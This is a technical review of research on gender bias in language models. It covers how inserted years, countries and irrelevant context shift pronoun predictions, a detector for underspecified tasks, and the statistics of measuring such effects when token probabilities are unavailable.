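Along the fitted line, over the 19 steps from Afghanistan (the first country) to Iceland (the last), the probability of female words in BERT-large rises by about 7 percentage points and the probability of male words falls by about 11. In RoBERTa-large, both probabilities change by about 5 points. These are clear shifts, considering that a country's name gives almost no information about a person's gender.

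With dates, the female words gain probability but the male words lose hardly any, so most of the gain comes from other words. McMilin notes that both models became more likely to predict gendered words of either kind after 2000. The verbs may partly explain this. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a consistent shift between past and present or future verb forms when years are inserted into sentences. A sentence with "is" or "will be" fits a recent year better than 1801, which could leave more probability for an ordinary subject such as "he" or "she".

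The fine-tuned models didn't quite behave as McMilin expected. Adding the birthplace made the slope for countries smaller, and BERT-large's male slope for countries (−0.589) almost equals that of the model trained with birthplaces (−0.591). She warns that the slopes are useful only for comparing models on the same list, because a step between two countries isn't comparable to a step between two dates. She also thinks the true relationship is unlikely to be a straight line.

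In *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin raised the number of sentences per value to 60 by using five verb forms. She also added the base versions of both models and dropped the Reddit forums because she couldn't find clearly neutral names. The 2024 study keeps the 60 sentences per value but uses one word order and ten verb forms.

The abstract of the 2024 study, which McMilin published in March 2024, covers models only up to GPT-3.5. After she submitted the paper, OpenAI made the token probabilities of its GPT-4 models available, and a later version includes tests of those models from February 2024. Most of the slopes in the study appear only in graphs, so the comparisons below are of their relative size.

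### Model size

McMilin found that model size made relatively little difference across models ranging from BERT-base (110 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, so we can't use that model to extend the range.

The fairest way to test the effect of size is to compare two sizes of the same model. The 2022 tests of BERT and RoBERTa in base and large versions also showed no obvious trend, but the large versions have only about three times as many parameters. Comparisons across larger gaps in size also involve different model families. BERT and GPT-3 differ in training objective and training text, and only GPT-3 needed a prompt. McMilin tested only the largest GPT-3, so these other differences could be hiding an effect of size.

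By contrast, *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the genders that models associate with different spaces, reports consistently stronger bias in the larger models of a family. Larger models might well learn stereotypes about places more thoroughly without learning a stronger link between years and pronouns. McMilin also tested only one copy of each model, so chance differences between pretraining runs could have affected the results. The claim that size doesn't matter for dates is therefore plausible but weakly supported.

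### Training objective

BART and the UL2 models, which were trained to reconstruct text corrupted in several ways, tended to have the smallest slopes. McMilin speculates that varied objectives give a model more of the information it needs to predict each word during training, so it relies less on the date.

These models also gave pronouns little probability at all, and that alone makes the slopes smaller. Consider two models in which "she" rises from 30% to 50% of the probability that goes to "he" and "she" together:

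| Probability of "he" and "she" together | Change in "she" | Change in "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.27 to 0.45 | 0.63 to 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.05 | 0.04 |

The date changes the balance between the pronouns equally in both models, but McMilin's measure is nine times larger for the first model. She acknowledges that the low probabilities confound any explanation of the small slopes, and notes that the models also differ in architecture and amount of training data.

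The probabilities may be low because a gap in BART and UL2 can stand for several words. The answer could begin with "the boy" or "my sister", so the first token could be "the" or "my".

A better measure would divide each pronoun's probability by the sum of the two, or use the logarithm of their ratio. The log ratio ln(p(she)/p(he)) rises by 0.85 in both rows of the table. Recalculating the slopes this way from the token probabilities for BART and UL2 would show whether their small size is an artifact of the original measure.

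BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT models generally showed similar links, which also counts against McMilin's explanation. If missing information in training produced the link, the GPT models should have had clearly larger slopes than BERT, because BERT's masked training leaves more clues to gender visible. They didn't, though differences in size and prompts could be hiding the effect. The instructions in the prompts can't be the only cause of the link, because BERT and RoBERTa showed it without receiving any.

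### Training stage

Supervised fine-tuning and human feedback appeared to affect the link most. McMilin suggests this could be because the datasets for these stages are small compared with the pretraining text. The link doesn't consistently weaken or strengthen with more training, since it was stronger in GPT-4 Turbo Preview than in GPT-4, and both had gone through these stages.

The main comparison is between the original GPT-3, text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had human feedback. These stages aren't the only difference, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model also trained on program code. Tuned models also respond to instructions more readily than the original GPT-3, which could have changed how much probability went to pronouns under the three prompts. For the newer chat models, McMilin had to use a different interface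 that presents the sentence as a user's message.

UL2 and Flan-UL2 make a cleaner pair because they have the same size and pretraining, but they are also among the models that assigned little probability to pronouns.

Neutral pronouns also make the slopes harder to interpret. The early models rarely filled the gap with "they", but McMilin saw it more often in the GPT-4 family. If training on human feedback makes a model answer "they" nearly every time, the male and female slopes both shrink towards zero, even if the date still affects which of the two the model would otherwise choose. Answering "they" would be an improvement for many users, but the slopes alone can't distinguish such a model from one that has no link between date and gender.

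A relatively small amount of extra training can plausibly change such associations. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on books from single decades and asked them to describe people. Llama 3 trained on books from the 1950s described a chief executive as a man in 60% of answers and as a woman in 8%. With books from the 2010s, the shares were 42% and 22%. The researchers varied the date of the training text rather than a date in the prompt, so the result concerns how a model picks up a period's associations, not whether mentioning a year in the prompt brings them out.

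### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated McMilin's date or country test on models from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how strongly current models link years to pronouns. The original comparison also can't be rerun in full, because OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 and early GPT-3.5 models.

The closest recent work, *Guilt by Association* (2026), shows that incidental context still changes the predicted gender. The study tested 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, such as a cosmetics store, by putting each into a sentence about an unnamed person, followed by a sentence that asked for the person's gender. The first sentence either connected the person with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store") or only placed it nearby ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). Each had a control without the concept, such as "Someone was walking down the street".

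Every model shifted towards the stereotyped pronoun, and the shift in the indirect sentences was on average 81% of the direct shift. Shifts were measured as changes in log odds, which avoids the problem with BART and UL2. Walking past a shop is very weak evidence of a person's gender, so these shifts are largely spurious if the answer is supposed to be about that person. Cosmetics have a strong gender stereotype but a bare year doesn't, so the effect of a year could be much weaker.

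For countries, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compares the gender associations of eight models with surveys of people in four countries. When asked explicitly, five general-purpose models gave answers that correlated with the local survey at 0.81 on average. When the researchers elicited the associations implicitly, the correlation dropped by about 0.23 across the eight models, and six of them shifted significantly towards men. McMilin's sentences also test associations implicitly, so a model that describes a country's gender patterns accurately when asked could still favour "he" when it fills a gap.

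### Which interfaces return token probabilities

A tester can read the probability of every token from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Companies that sell access to their models decide what information to return, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google no longer returned token probabilities for several of their newest models.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
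| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Available to some users with reasoning switched off, with errors |
| Gemini 3 series | No longer available |
| Gemini 2.5 series | Conflicting reports from users |

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept requests for log probabilities or custom settings for how randomly it picks words. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove such requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Lists like this go out of date within weeks, and the example in OpenAI's *Create a model response* already uses a newer model, gpt-6.2-astra.

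Even when an API has a setting for returning token probabilities, it may not work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. Without alternatives, a tester who gets the answer "he" with probability 0.6 doesn't know how much of the remaining 0.4 belongs to "she".

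Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini and removed them about a year later. Dong (2025) announced them on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that they had stopped working overnight for Gemini 3, and one user lost them for Gemini 2.5 too. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked whether the change was a mistake. The reply on Google's forum was that it was intended.

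Token probabilities are of limited use for reasoning models. If the intermediate steps already use "she", the probability of "she" in the answer will be close to 1, even if another run would have used "he". The tester therefore needs to measure how often each pronoun appears in the answer over many runs.

### Repeated sampling as a substitute

A tester without access to token probabilities can put the same question to the model many times and count the answers. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which introduces a program for running psychology experiments on language models, tests both approaches. The researchers gave a model sentences about people with invented names and checked whether it continued with "he" or "she". People tend to use "she" more for names like Corla than for names like Corlak, and the model showed the same tendency in both the counts of completed sentences and the pronoun probabilities.

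Counting adds random error. If the true probability of "she" is p and the tester draws n independent answers, the standard error of the observed share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.5 and 100 draws, the standard error is 0.05, so the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points either way. For p = 0.3, the margin is about 9 points. If "she" never appears in 100 draws, its probability could still be as high as about 3%.

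The difference between two dates has a larger error because both shares are uncertain. With 100 draws for each date and shares near one half, the margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points. The rise of about 7 points that BERT-large showed for female words between the first and the last country would be lost in this noise. A margin of 5 points takes nearly 770 draws per date.

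Fitting a line through many dates uses the draws from all of them. With 30 evenly spaced dates and 100 draws per date, the margin of error for the change between the two ends of the line is about 6 points. Using the same 3,000 draws on only the first and last dates would reduce the margin to 3.6 points, but the tester couldn't see whether the change in between is gradual. It is better to spread each date's draws over the 60 sentences than to use only one, because a single sentence may be unusual.

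Only usable answers count in the formula. If 40 of 100 answers are "they" or refusals, 60 remain for comparing "he" with "she", and the margin of error grows from 10 to about 13 points. *SPAGBias* used 50 answers for each space, but some models refused so often that a space could end up with no data.

Sampling also depends on temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "he" has a probability of 55% and "she" 45%, a temperature of 0.2 changes them to 73% and 27%. At zero the model always answers "he", so a nearly even choice looks like a fixed preference. A tester who wants to estimate the original probabilities needs a temperature of 1. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users set the temperature, so counts from that model describe its behaviour under OpenAI's setting.

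The margins of error cover only the randomness of the draws. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), four commercial models guessed the sex of patients from case descriptions. ChatGPT guessed female in 70% of cases (95% interval 66% to 75%) and Gemini in 36% (32% to 41%). But all four models labelled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case male. With more cardiology cases in the set, every model's female share would have been lower, possibly by much more than the few points covered by the intervals.

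## Using a changed date to tell whether a question has a settled answer

The link between dates and pronouns could also help detect sentences that don't settle which pronoun is right. A program could give a model the same sentence twice, once with an early year and once with a late one, and flag the sentence if the pronoun probabilities changed. McMilin built a detector on this idea because the model alone is enough to find predictions the link could distort, while correcting the link requires outside data or assumptions.

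She hypothesizes that adding a date shifts the model's pronoun predictions only if the task is unspecified. The 3,000 neutral sentences from her first method never state the person's gender, so they can't show what happens when the task is specified. For that she needed sentences that do state the gender, where the year should make no difference.

### The Task Specification Metric

McMilin puts a year in front of each test sentence, as in "In 1901, the doctor told someone that ____ would be on vacation next week." The years run from 1901 to 2016, a later range than before, because some of the occupations in the sentences are modern. The model reads each sentence twice, with the earliest and the latest year. For each reading, let s be the share, in per cent, that female words have of the probability given to gendered words among the five most probable tokens. The Task Specification Metric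 is

$$M = \left| s_{\text{latest}} - s_{\text{earliest}} \right|$$

If the female share rises from 30% to 50%, M is 20. McMilin classes a sentence as unspecified if M is above 0.5, which is only half a percentage point, and as well-specified otherwise. She chose this threshold for convenience and didn't tune it. Her hypothesis predicts a shift towards women in later years, but M measures only the size of the shift, so a shift towards "he" counts as well.

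In *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin used an earlier version of the measure, which she called an uncertainty metric. She ran every sentence with 30 different years and compared the average result for the first several years with the average for the last several. This took 14,400 inputs per model, compared with 960 for the two-year version.

### Eight sentences about a doctor

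McMilin illustrates the metric with eight sentences that begin "The doctor told". If the sentence ends "that ____ would be on vacation next week", the gap refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown even when the other person is a man or a woman. If it ends "that ____ would be at risk without the vaccination", the gap refers to the person the doctor is addressing. Only two of the eight sentences are well-specified, because only two have this second ending and identify that person as a man or a woman. The table gives M for two sizes of RoBERTa and for two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 (supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (human feedback).

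| Ending | Person addressed | Settled? | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation | the man | No | 15.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Vacation | the woman | No | 4.0 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 16.6 |
| Vacation | someone | No | 13.3 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Vacation | the patient | No | 14.7 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Vaccination | the man | Yes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
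| Vaccination | the woman | Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vaccination | someone | No | 41.3 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Vaccination | the patient | No | 19.2 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 26.7 |

McMilin also tested two sizes of BERT, bringing the total to 48 scores, and the threshold classifies 46 of them correctly. One error is RoBERTa-base's score of 0.7 for the woman at risk, which leads the detector to wrongly treat the question as unsettled. The other is the score of 0.0 from the GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback when the doctor tells the man about the vacation, which leads the detector to wrongly treat the doctor's gender as settled.

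A threshold of 1.0 would have avoided the false alarm without missing any more sentences. *Exploiting Selection Bias on Underspecified Tasks in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) used that threshold and classified all eight sentences correctly for BERT and RoBERTa. The scores for those models are identical in the 2022 and 2024 papers, so the table's scores probably come from the older measure, which averaged several years. Scores from two single years may be noisier.

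The missed sentence fits a pattern. In five of the six models, changing the date affects the choice of pronoun for the doctor less when the doctor is talking to a man than to a woman. BERT-large scores 1.8 with the man and 27.3 with the woman. Perhaps "doctor" and "man" both push the model towards "he", and it is nearly certain already, so the date can't change its prediction much.

### The extended and simplified Winogender sets

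For a larger test, McMilin extended the Winogender sentences by using four ways of referring to the second person in each sentence ("the man", "the woman", "someone" and a specific term such as "the patient"). With 60 occupations and two endings for each, this gives 60 × 2 × 4 = 480 sentences. A sentence is well-specified if it mentions a man or a woman and the gap refers to that person. This is true of 120 sentences, and the other 360 are unspecified.

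A model also has to work out whom the gap refers to, and McMilin admits that she had to read most of the sentences carefully herself. To separate this difficulty from the detection of missing information, she wrote a simplified set with only one person per sentence. For example, "The engineer informed the client that ____ would need more time to complete the project" became:

- "The female engineer said that ____ would need more time to complete the project."
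- "The male engineer said that ____ would need more time to complete the project."
- "The engineer said that ____ would need more time to complete the project."

Twelve occupations had sentences that she couldn't easily shorten. The remaining 48 give 144 sentences, of which 96 state the gender and 48 don't.

### Detection accuracy

Three quarters of the tasks in the extended set are unspecified, so a detector that flagged every task would be right 75% of the time. McMilin therefore reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unspecified tasks flagged and the share of well-specified tasks left unflagged. Flagging everything gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

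| Model | Extended: flagged / left unflagged | Extended: balanced accuracy | Simplified: flagged / left unflagged | Simplified: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 79% / 89% | 0.84 | 75% / 39% | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 74% / 95% | 0.85 | 92% / 100% | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5, human feedback | 71% / 74% | 0.73 | 94% / 88% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 24% / 100% | 0.62 | 27% / 100% | 0.64 |
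| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 47% / 93% | 0.70 | 75% / 100% | 0.86 |

In each pair, the first number is the share of unspecified sentences that the detector flagged, and the second is the share of well-specified sentences that it did not flag. The two rates for GPT-4 Turbo Preview on the simplified set average 0.875, so the published 0.86 probably comes from rounding or a small error.

Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did best on both sets. Some other models did no better than guessing, and UL2 scored 0.45 on the simplified set. On the extended set, the larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and BART each beat their smaller versions.

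The older measure did better on RoBERTa-large. McMilin reported that, with a threshold of 1.0, it flagged 90.0% of the unspecified sentences that mention a man or a woman other than the person in the gap, which she considered the hardest kind. It left 91.7% of the well-specified sentences unflagged. The newer measure flagged only 79% of all unspecified sentences, even though its lower threshold of 0.5 should have produced more flags. The comparison isn't exact because the groups of sentences differ, but it suggests that averaging several years made the older measure more reliable.

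These results are historical, since the newest model in the table is from early 2024. Repeating the test on a current model that doesn't return token probabilities would be expensive. If the female share is near one half, measuring a difference to within half a percentage point would take about 77,000 sampled answers for each year tested. With a threshold of ten points, measuring to within ten points would take about 190 answers per year tested, but many of the doctor sentences without a settled answer score below ten.

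### Whether a date can move a settled answer

RoBERTa-large's results contradict the "only if". On the simplified set, the detector flagged 59 of the 96 well-specified sentences (61%). In those 59, changing the year shifted the pronoun prediction by more than half a percentage point even though the sentence described the person as male or female. The detector flagged 75% of the unspecified sentences, but with so few sentences, the difference could be due to chance.

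The other BERT and RoBERTa models had the same problem, leaving between 30% and 51% unflagged. This is strange, because the simplified sentences are easier for a person to read, and McMilin says the result needs further investigation. The GPT models may have benefited from their instruction to fill in a gendered pronoun, which BERT and RoBERTa didn't receive. Another possibility is that the pronoun in "said that ____" could refer to someone other than the speaker. Rewriting the sentences as "The engineer, a woman, said that she herself" with "she" hidden would test the second possibility, because "herself" rules out any other person, but it would also reveal the missing pronoun.

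#### What an ideal learner would do

The threshold is so low that even a well-behaved model could set off false alarms. Suppose a model has learned the proportions in its training text perfectly, and a clue such as "female" is equally informative in every year. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{she} \mid \text{clue, year})}{p(\text{he} \mid \text{clue, year})} = \frac{p(\text{she} \mid \text{year})}{p(\text{he} \mid \text{year})} \times \frac{p(\text{clue} \mid \text{she})}{p(\text{clue} \mid \text{he})}$$

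The last fraction is the same for both years, so changing the year multiplies the odds of "she" by the same factor whether or not the sentence contains a clue. If the female share rises from 30% to 50% in a sentence without a clue, the odds go from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3. The table applies this factor to other starting points.

| Female share, early year | Female share, late year | M | Flagged? |
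|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20 | Yes |
| 90% | 95.5% | 5.5 | Yes |
| 99% | 99.57% | 0.57 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 99.96% | 0.06 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.13 | No |

A model that assigns 99% probability to "she" after "the female engineer" would still cause a false alarm. With this factor, that probability must be at least 99.1% to avoid one. So the "only if" is strictly true only when the clue leaves no doubt, and the metric partly measures how close the model is to certainty.

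The last row is more worrying. If a model gives "he" 99.9% for a plumber purely because of the job, changing the date shifts that probability too little for the detector to notice. Strong stereotypes can therefore hide missing information in the cases where a warning would be most useful. McMilin found that the older measure did worse on the most male-dominated occupations, from plumber to electrician, and suggested that the link between gender and occupation was overpowering the weaker link between gender and date. The calculation gives the same result without the two links competing. Their effects add in the log odds, but the probability is already so close to its limit that the date can barely change it.

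Researchers could test this account by comparing changes in log odds. If changing the year shifts the log odds equally in "the female engineer" and "the engineer", stating the gender doesn't remove the link with the date and only pushes the probability towards its limit. If the shift is much smaller after "female", that would support McMilin's account in a way the present metric can't. The test would need the probabilities of both pronouns, however small. When "she" is the only one of the two among the five most probable tokens in both readings, its share is 100% each time and M is 0, even if the probability of "he" changed.

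#### The toy model doesn't settle it

McMilin also tested the idea on artificial data, where W stands for the date and X for the text. She raised the weight of W in the equation for X from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1, and reported that only the unspecified task was sensitive to this weight. But this changes the equation that generates the data, whereas adding a year to a sentence changes the input to a trained model.

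The second operation gives a different result. Among the selected cases, the slope from X to Y was 1.76 in the well-specified task and −0.80 in the unspecified one. Raising W by one unit raises X by one unit, so it moves the prediction more in the *well-specified* task. This happens because X adds gender and date into a single number, and the predictor can't separate them. A language model can separate them because "female" and "1901" are different words, so the toy model is poor evidence for or against the detector.

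### Why the detector misses most cases with GPT-4

With GPT-4, the detector raised no false alarms, but it flagged only 24% (about 86 of 360) of the unspecified sentences in the extended set. McMilin offers two explanations for results like this.

One is that the model links dates to gender only weakly, so changing the year has little effect on its pronouns. This would explain why there were few flags and no false alarms. It also fits the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo Preview, which had a stronger date link and a higher detection rate, though two models are too few to establish a relationship. A better test would use the same model but replace the years with words that affect its pronouns more. McMilin reports that countries gave results similar to dates for her earlier measure, so they would be a natural choice. If the weak link is the cause, the detection rate should rise.

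Her other explanation is that the later GPT models were trained on the Winogender sentences, which are well known, and that this weakened the date link. The simplified set, which is worded differently, gives some evidence against this for GPT-4, whose detection rate rose only from 24% to 27%. The rate for GPT-4 Turbo Preview rose from 47% to 75%, as expected if exposure were the cause. But the rate also rose from 74% to 92% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which came before the decline that exposure is supposed to explain, so the simpler grammar alone may explain these increases.

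For a cleaner test, a tester could write new sentences that match the old ones in length and difficulty, then give both sets to the same model. A higher detection rate on the new sentences would suggest that the old ones were in the model's training data. The tester could also draw on the 31,756 sentences about gender and occupation that Wang introduced in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, but would still need to sort them into well-specified and unspecified ones. Models trained since their publication may have been trained on these sentences too.

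GPT-4 may also have often answered "they". McMilin included the probability of neutral pronouns in the calculation, but a model that answers "they" with the same high probability for both years shows almost no change. The detector then counts the sentence as a miss, even though "they" is a good answer when the gender is unknown. The raw outputs would show how many of GPT-4's misses happened this way. If many did, the 24% figure is a poor measure of how often GPT-4 would guess a gender.

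### The comparison with human uncertainty

In *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin claims that the earlier measure "matches human uncertainty". She compared the scores with her own classification of the sentences and didn't ask people how certain they were. The measure therefore matches her rule that a pronoun's gender is settled if the sentence states the gender of the person it refers to.

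Rudinger and colleagues asked online workers whom a visible pronoun referred to, not whether they could have supplied the pronoun. To test McMilin's claim, a researcher would hide the pronoun, offer "he", "she" and "can't tell", and compare the share of people who choose "can't tell" with the metric for each sentence. Some people would surely choose "he" for the plumber. If the metric showed no uncertainty for that sentence, the model would match their judgement but still be wrong by McMilin's rule.

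### What the error rates mean for a working system

Unspecified requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in these test sets, which would make a flag less reliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are unspecified and the detector performs as it did for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the extended set. It would flag 74% of the unspecified requests, or 37. It would also flag 5% of the 950 well-specified ones, or about 48, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

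If π is the proportion of requests that are unspecified, t the share of them that the detector flags and f the share of well-specified requests that it flags by mistake, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

With t = 0.74 and f = 0.05, 44% of flags are correct when π is 5%, but 98% are correct when π is 75%, as it is on the extended set. Half are correct when about 6.3% of requests are unspecified. The next table applies the rates from the extended set to the same 1,000 requests.

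| Model | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 40 | 105 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 37 | 48 | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 24 | 67 | 26% |

These rates are uncertain. The 5% false-alarm rate comes from 6 errors in 120 sentences, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 10%, or 22 to 100 false flags in this example. GPT-4 raised no false alarms, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which would add up to 23 false flags to its 12 correct ones. These ranges also assume that real requests resemble sentences about occupations. Longer texts usually contain more clues, which could make settled answers more certain, but they also give the model more chances to confuse one person with another.

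The method also takes more computation when it runs, because a program has to query the model with two different years. Getting the answer to the user's original wording as well takes a third query.

### Using the method for other questions

To apply the method elsewhere, a developer needs to replace the year with another word that shouldn't affect the answer but shifts the model's answer when there is no better evidence. The developer also needs to group the possible answers, as McMilin groups "she" with "her". Setting a threshold and measuring the errors requires pairs of test sentences, one with a settled answer and one without.

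The test is easiest to extend to other tasks where gender is the unknown. McMilin mentions translation from languages without gendered pronouns, where a program often has to choose between "he" and "she" in English. Turkish, for example, uses "o" for both. Varying the year could still work here because the missing fact is the same.

McMilin says that other uses require knowledge of the subject. One of her demonstrations on Hugging Face replaces gender with vehicles, using the sentence "He loaded up his truck and drove to the PLACE." The program hides "truck", replaces PLACE with "city", "neighborhood" or "farm", and compares the probability of "truck" or "pickup" with that of "car" or "sedan". A second sentence mentions "the bed of his truck", which makes a car very unlikely, and according to the demonstration the link between vehicle and place then largely disappears. The project's instructions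 on GitHub, *Reproducing Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, list this as the version for a "Generic NLP Task", meaning any language-processing task.

This shows that the procedure can be carried out with other words, but it is only one pair of sentences, with no measured accuracy. The place is also more relevant to the answer than the year is, since people take trucks to farms more often than to city centres and may choose a truck *because* the destination is a farm. McMilin's causal account requires that the changed word not be a cause of the answer, so the vehicle example doesn't really meet her condition. The change in the model's prediction can still indicate that the sentence leaves the vehicle open, but it doesn't show that the model is relying on an irrelevant association.

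Changing the year would be a bad test for many questions because the correct answer depends on it. Britain's standard rate of VAT was 17.5% in 1995 and 20% in 2016, so a model should give different answers for the two years. A detector that treated this change as a sign of missing information would flag a question that has a clear answer. For most questions, nobody has yet found a word that is irrelevant to the correct answer but reliably changes the model's answer. Finding one requires measuring the association first, much as McMilin did for dates before building the detector.

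### What to do with a flagged request

A flag doesn't identify the missing information, so the developer has to decide in advance how the system should respond. For pronouns, McMilin suggests replacing the model's choice with "they". More generally, McMilin proposes applying a fixed rule for the subject or searching for the missing information.

The right choice depends partly on whether there is a real person whose gender can be found. If a letter concerns a particular engineer, the program could check the staff directory or ask the user. If the engineer is invented, it should use neutral wording or vary the gender across examples. False alarms also affect the choice. At the fine-tuned GPT-3.5's error rates, a system that asked about every flag would ask users 48 needless questions for every 37 useful ones, which would soon annoy them. Using "they" for every flag would usually do less harm.

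A developer could avoid the detector by always using "they". McMilin accepts this for "The doctor told the man that ____ would be on vacation next week", where the doctor's gender is unknown. She objects to it for "The doctor told the man that ____ would be at risk without the vaccination", because that sentence supplies the gender. "They" would also make the sentence less clear, since a reader could think the doctor and the man were both at risk.

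## Whether pronoun tests measure a stable property of a model

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 40% in a test sentence about a mechanic. This figure is useful only if the model would give a similar probability when the sentence appears in a letter, a report or a conversation. Researchers call this property contextual invariance, which means that irrelevant text doesn't change the answer. For example, putting "The sky is blue" before the sentence shouldn't affect the choice between "he" and "she".

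Every pronoun test relies on some form of contextual invariance. A Winogender score comes from a few hundred isolated sentences, and anyone who treats it as a fact about the model assumes that the same sentences would give much the same score in other contexts. McMilin's date test is unusual because it tests for a failure of invariance. The year has no bearing on a teenager's gender, yet the pronoun probabilities change when the year does. But anyone who attributes this change to the year in particular still assumes that other irrelevant text wouldn't have the same effect.

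McMilin raises a similar problem for tests of occupations. In the doctor sentences, the year and the person's role each shifted the probability RoBERTa-large gave to "she", and the two effects seemed roughly independent. A test of occupations could therefore give a different result if its sentences mentioned 1901.

### An irrelevant pronoun in the preceding sentence

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether pronoun tests measure a stable property of a model. They hid the pronoun in the 360 sentence templates of WinoPron and asked five open models to choose between the masculine and the feminine form. Each template mentions two people, and the missing pronoun clearly refers to one of them, whose gender is unknown, as in this example: "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ____ had completed the repair."

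The models answered each template on its own and after each of four added sentences. Two of these were unrelated statements, "The sky is blue" and "North is south". The other two differed only in the pronoun for the other person, as in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that her car would be ready" and the same sentence with "his". The customer's gender is no evidence about the mechanic's, so it would not change an invariant model's answer.

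The added pronoun changed the answers of all five models, generally towards the pronoun's gender. A feminine pronoun had a larger effect than a masculine one, perhaps partly because three of the models already preferred "he". The unrelated statements also changed the answers, but considerably less, except in Llama, whose answers moved no more on average after the gendered sentences than after the unrelated ones.

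Kumar and colleagues then compared the answers with published ratings of how feminine people consider various roles, which were available for 279 of the templates. Without added text, the ratings correlated significantly with the answers of every model except Gemma. Adding a sentence with a gendered pronoun weakened the correlation, which stayed significant only for Llama and only when the pronoun was masculine. In most models, this irrelevant pronoun predicted the answer better than the role's stereotype, the missing pronoun's grammatical form, or the order of the two options in the prompt.

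| Model | Preference without added text | Identified the right person | Template pairs with unexplained dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Very little | 62% | 27% |
| Phi-4 | "he" | 74% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | "he" | 74% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Slightly "she" | 58% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "he" | 45% | 19% |

The third column shows results from a separate check, in which Kumar and colleagues asked each model which of the two people the gap referred to. Guessing would give 50%, so these results are poor. They also suggest another explanation for the main finding, which is that the models misread the sentences. If a model links the gap to the customer, "she" is a reasonable answer after "her car", and it doesn't show that an irrelevant fact influenced the model. The check may understate the models' understanding, because a model can fill a gap correctly and still answer a direct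 question about it badly. Kumar and colleagues could examine the misreading explanation by repeating the analysis with only the templates that a model reads correctly.

The disappearance of the correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. If "her" in the preceding sentence makes a model answer "she" nearly every time, there is little variation left for stereotypes to explain. Two templates with true probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% would usually look identical after a few hundred answers, yet the stereotype could still affect the log odds as before. The sampling temperature of 0.5 adds to this problem because it squares the odds. If the added sentence raises the underlying probability of "she" from 50% to 70%, the observed share rises from 50% to about 84%. Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with gpt-oss-20b at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, and the answer rates changed only modestly.

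Whether the added pronoun is irrelevant depends on the use, as it did for dates. The pronoun has no bearing on the gender of a real mechanic. But people who appear in the same document, such as a history of a girls' school, may share a gender more often than chance would predict, so a model trained to predict text could have learned to use one person's pronoun as weak evidence about another's. The experiment has no human baseline, and Kumar and colleagues would like one, since the pronoun might influence people too.

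Even with these reservations, the result is a serious problem for anyone who compares models by a single bias score. A short sentence about someone else changed the scores, and real prompts usually contain far more context than that.

### What the 19% to 52% refers to

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether the added pronoun merely shifts a preference the model already has. If so, a developer might be able to measure the preference once and correct for the shift. They used Contextuality-by-Default, which compares the two sentences of a WinoPron pair in both orders.

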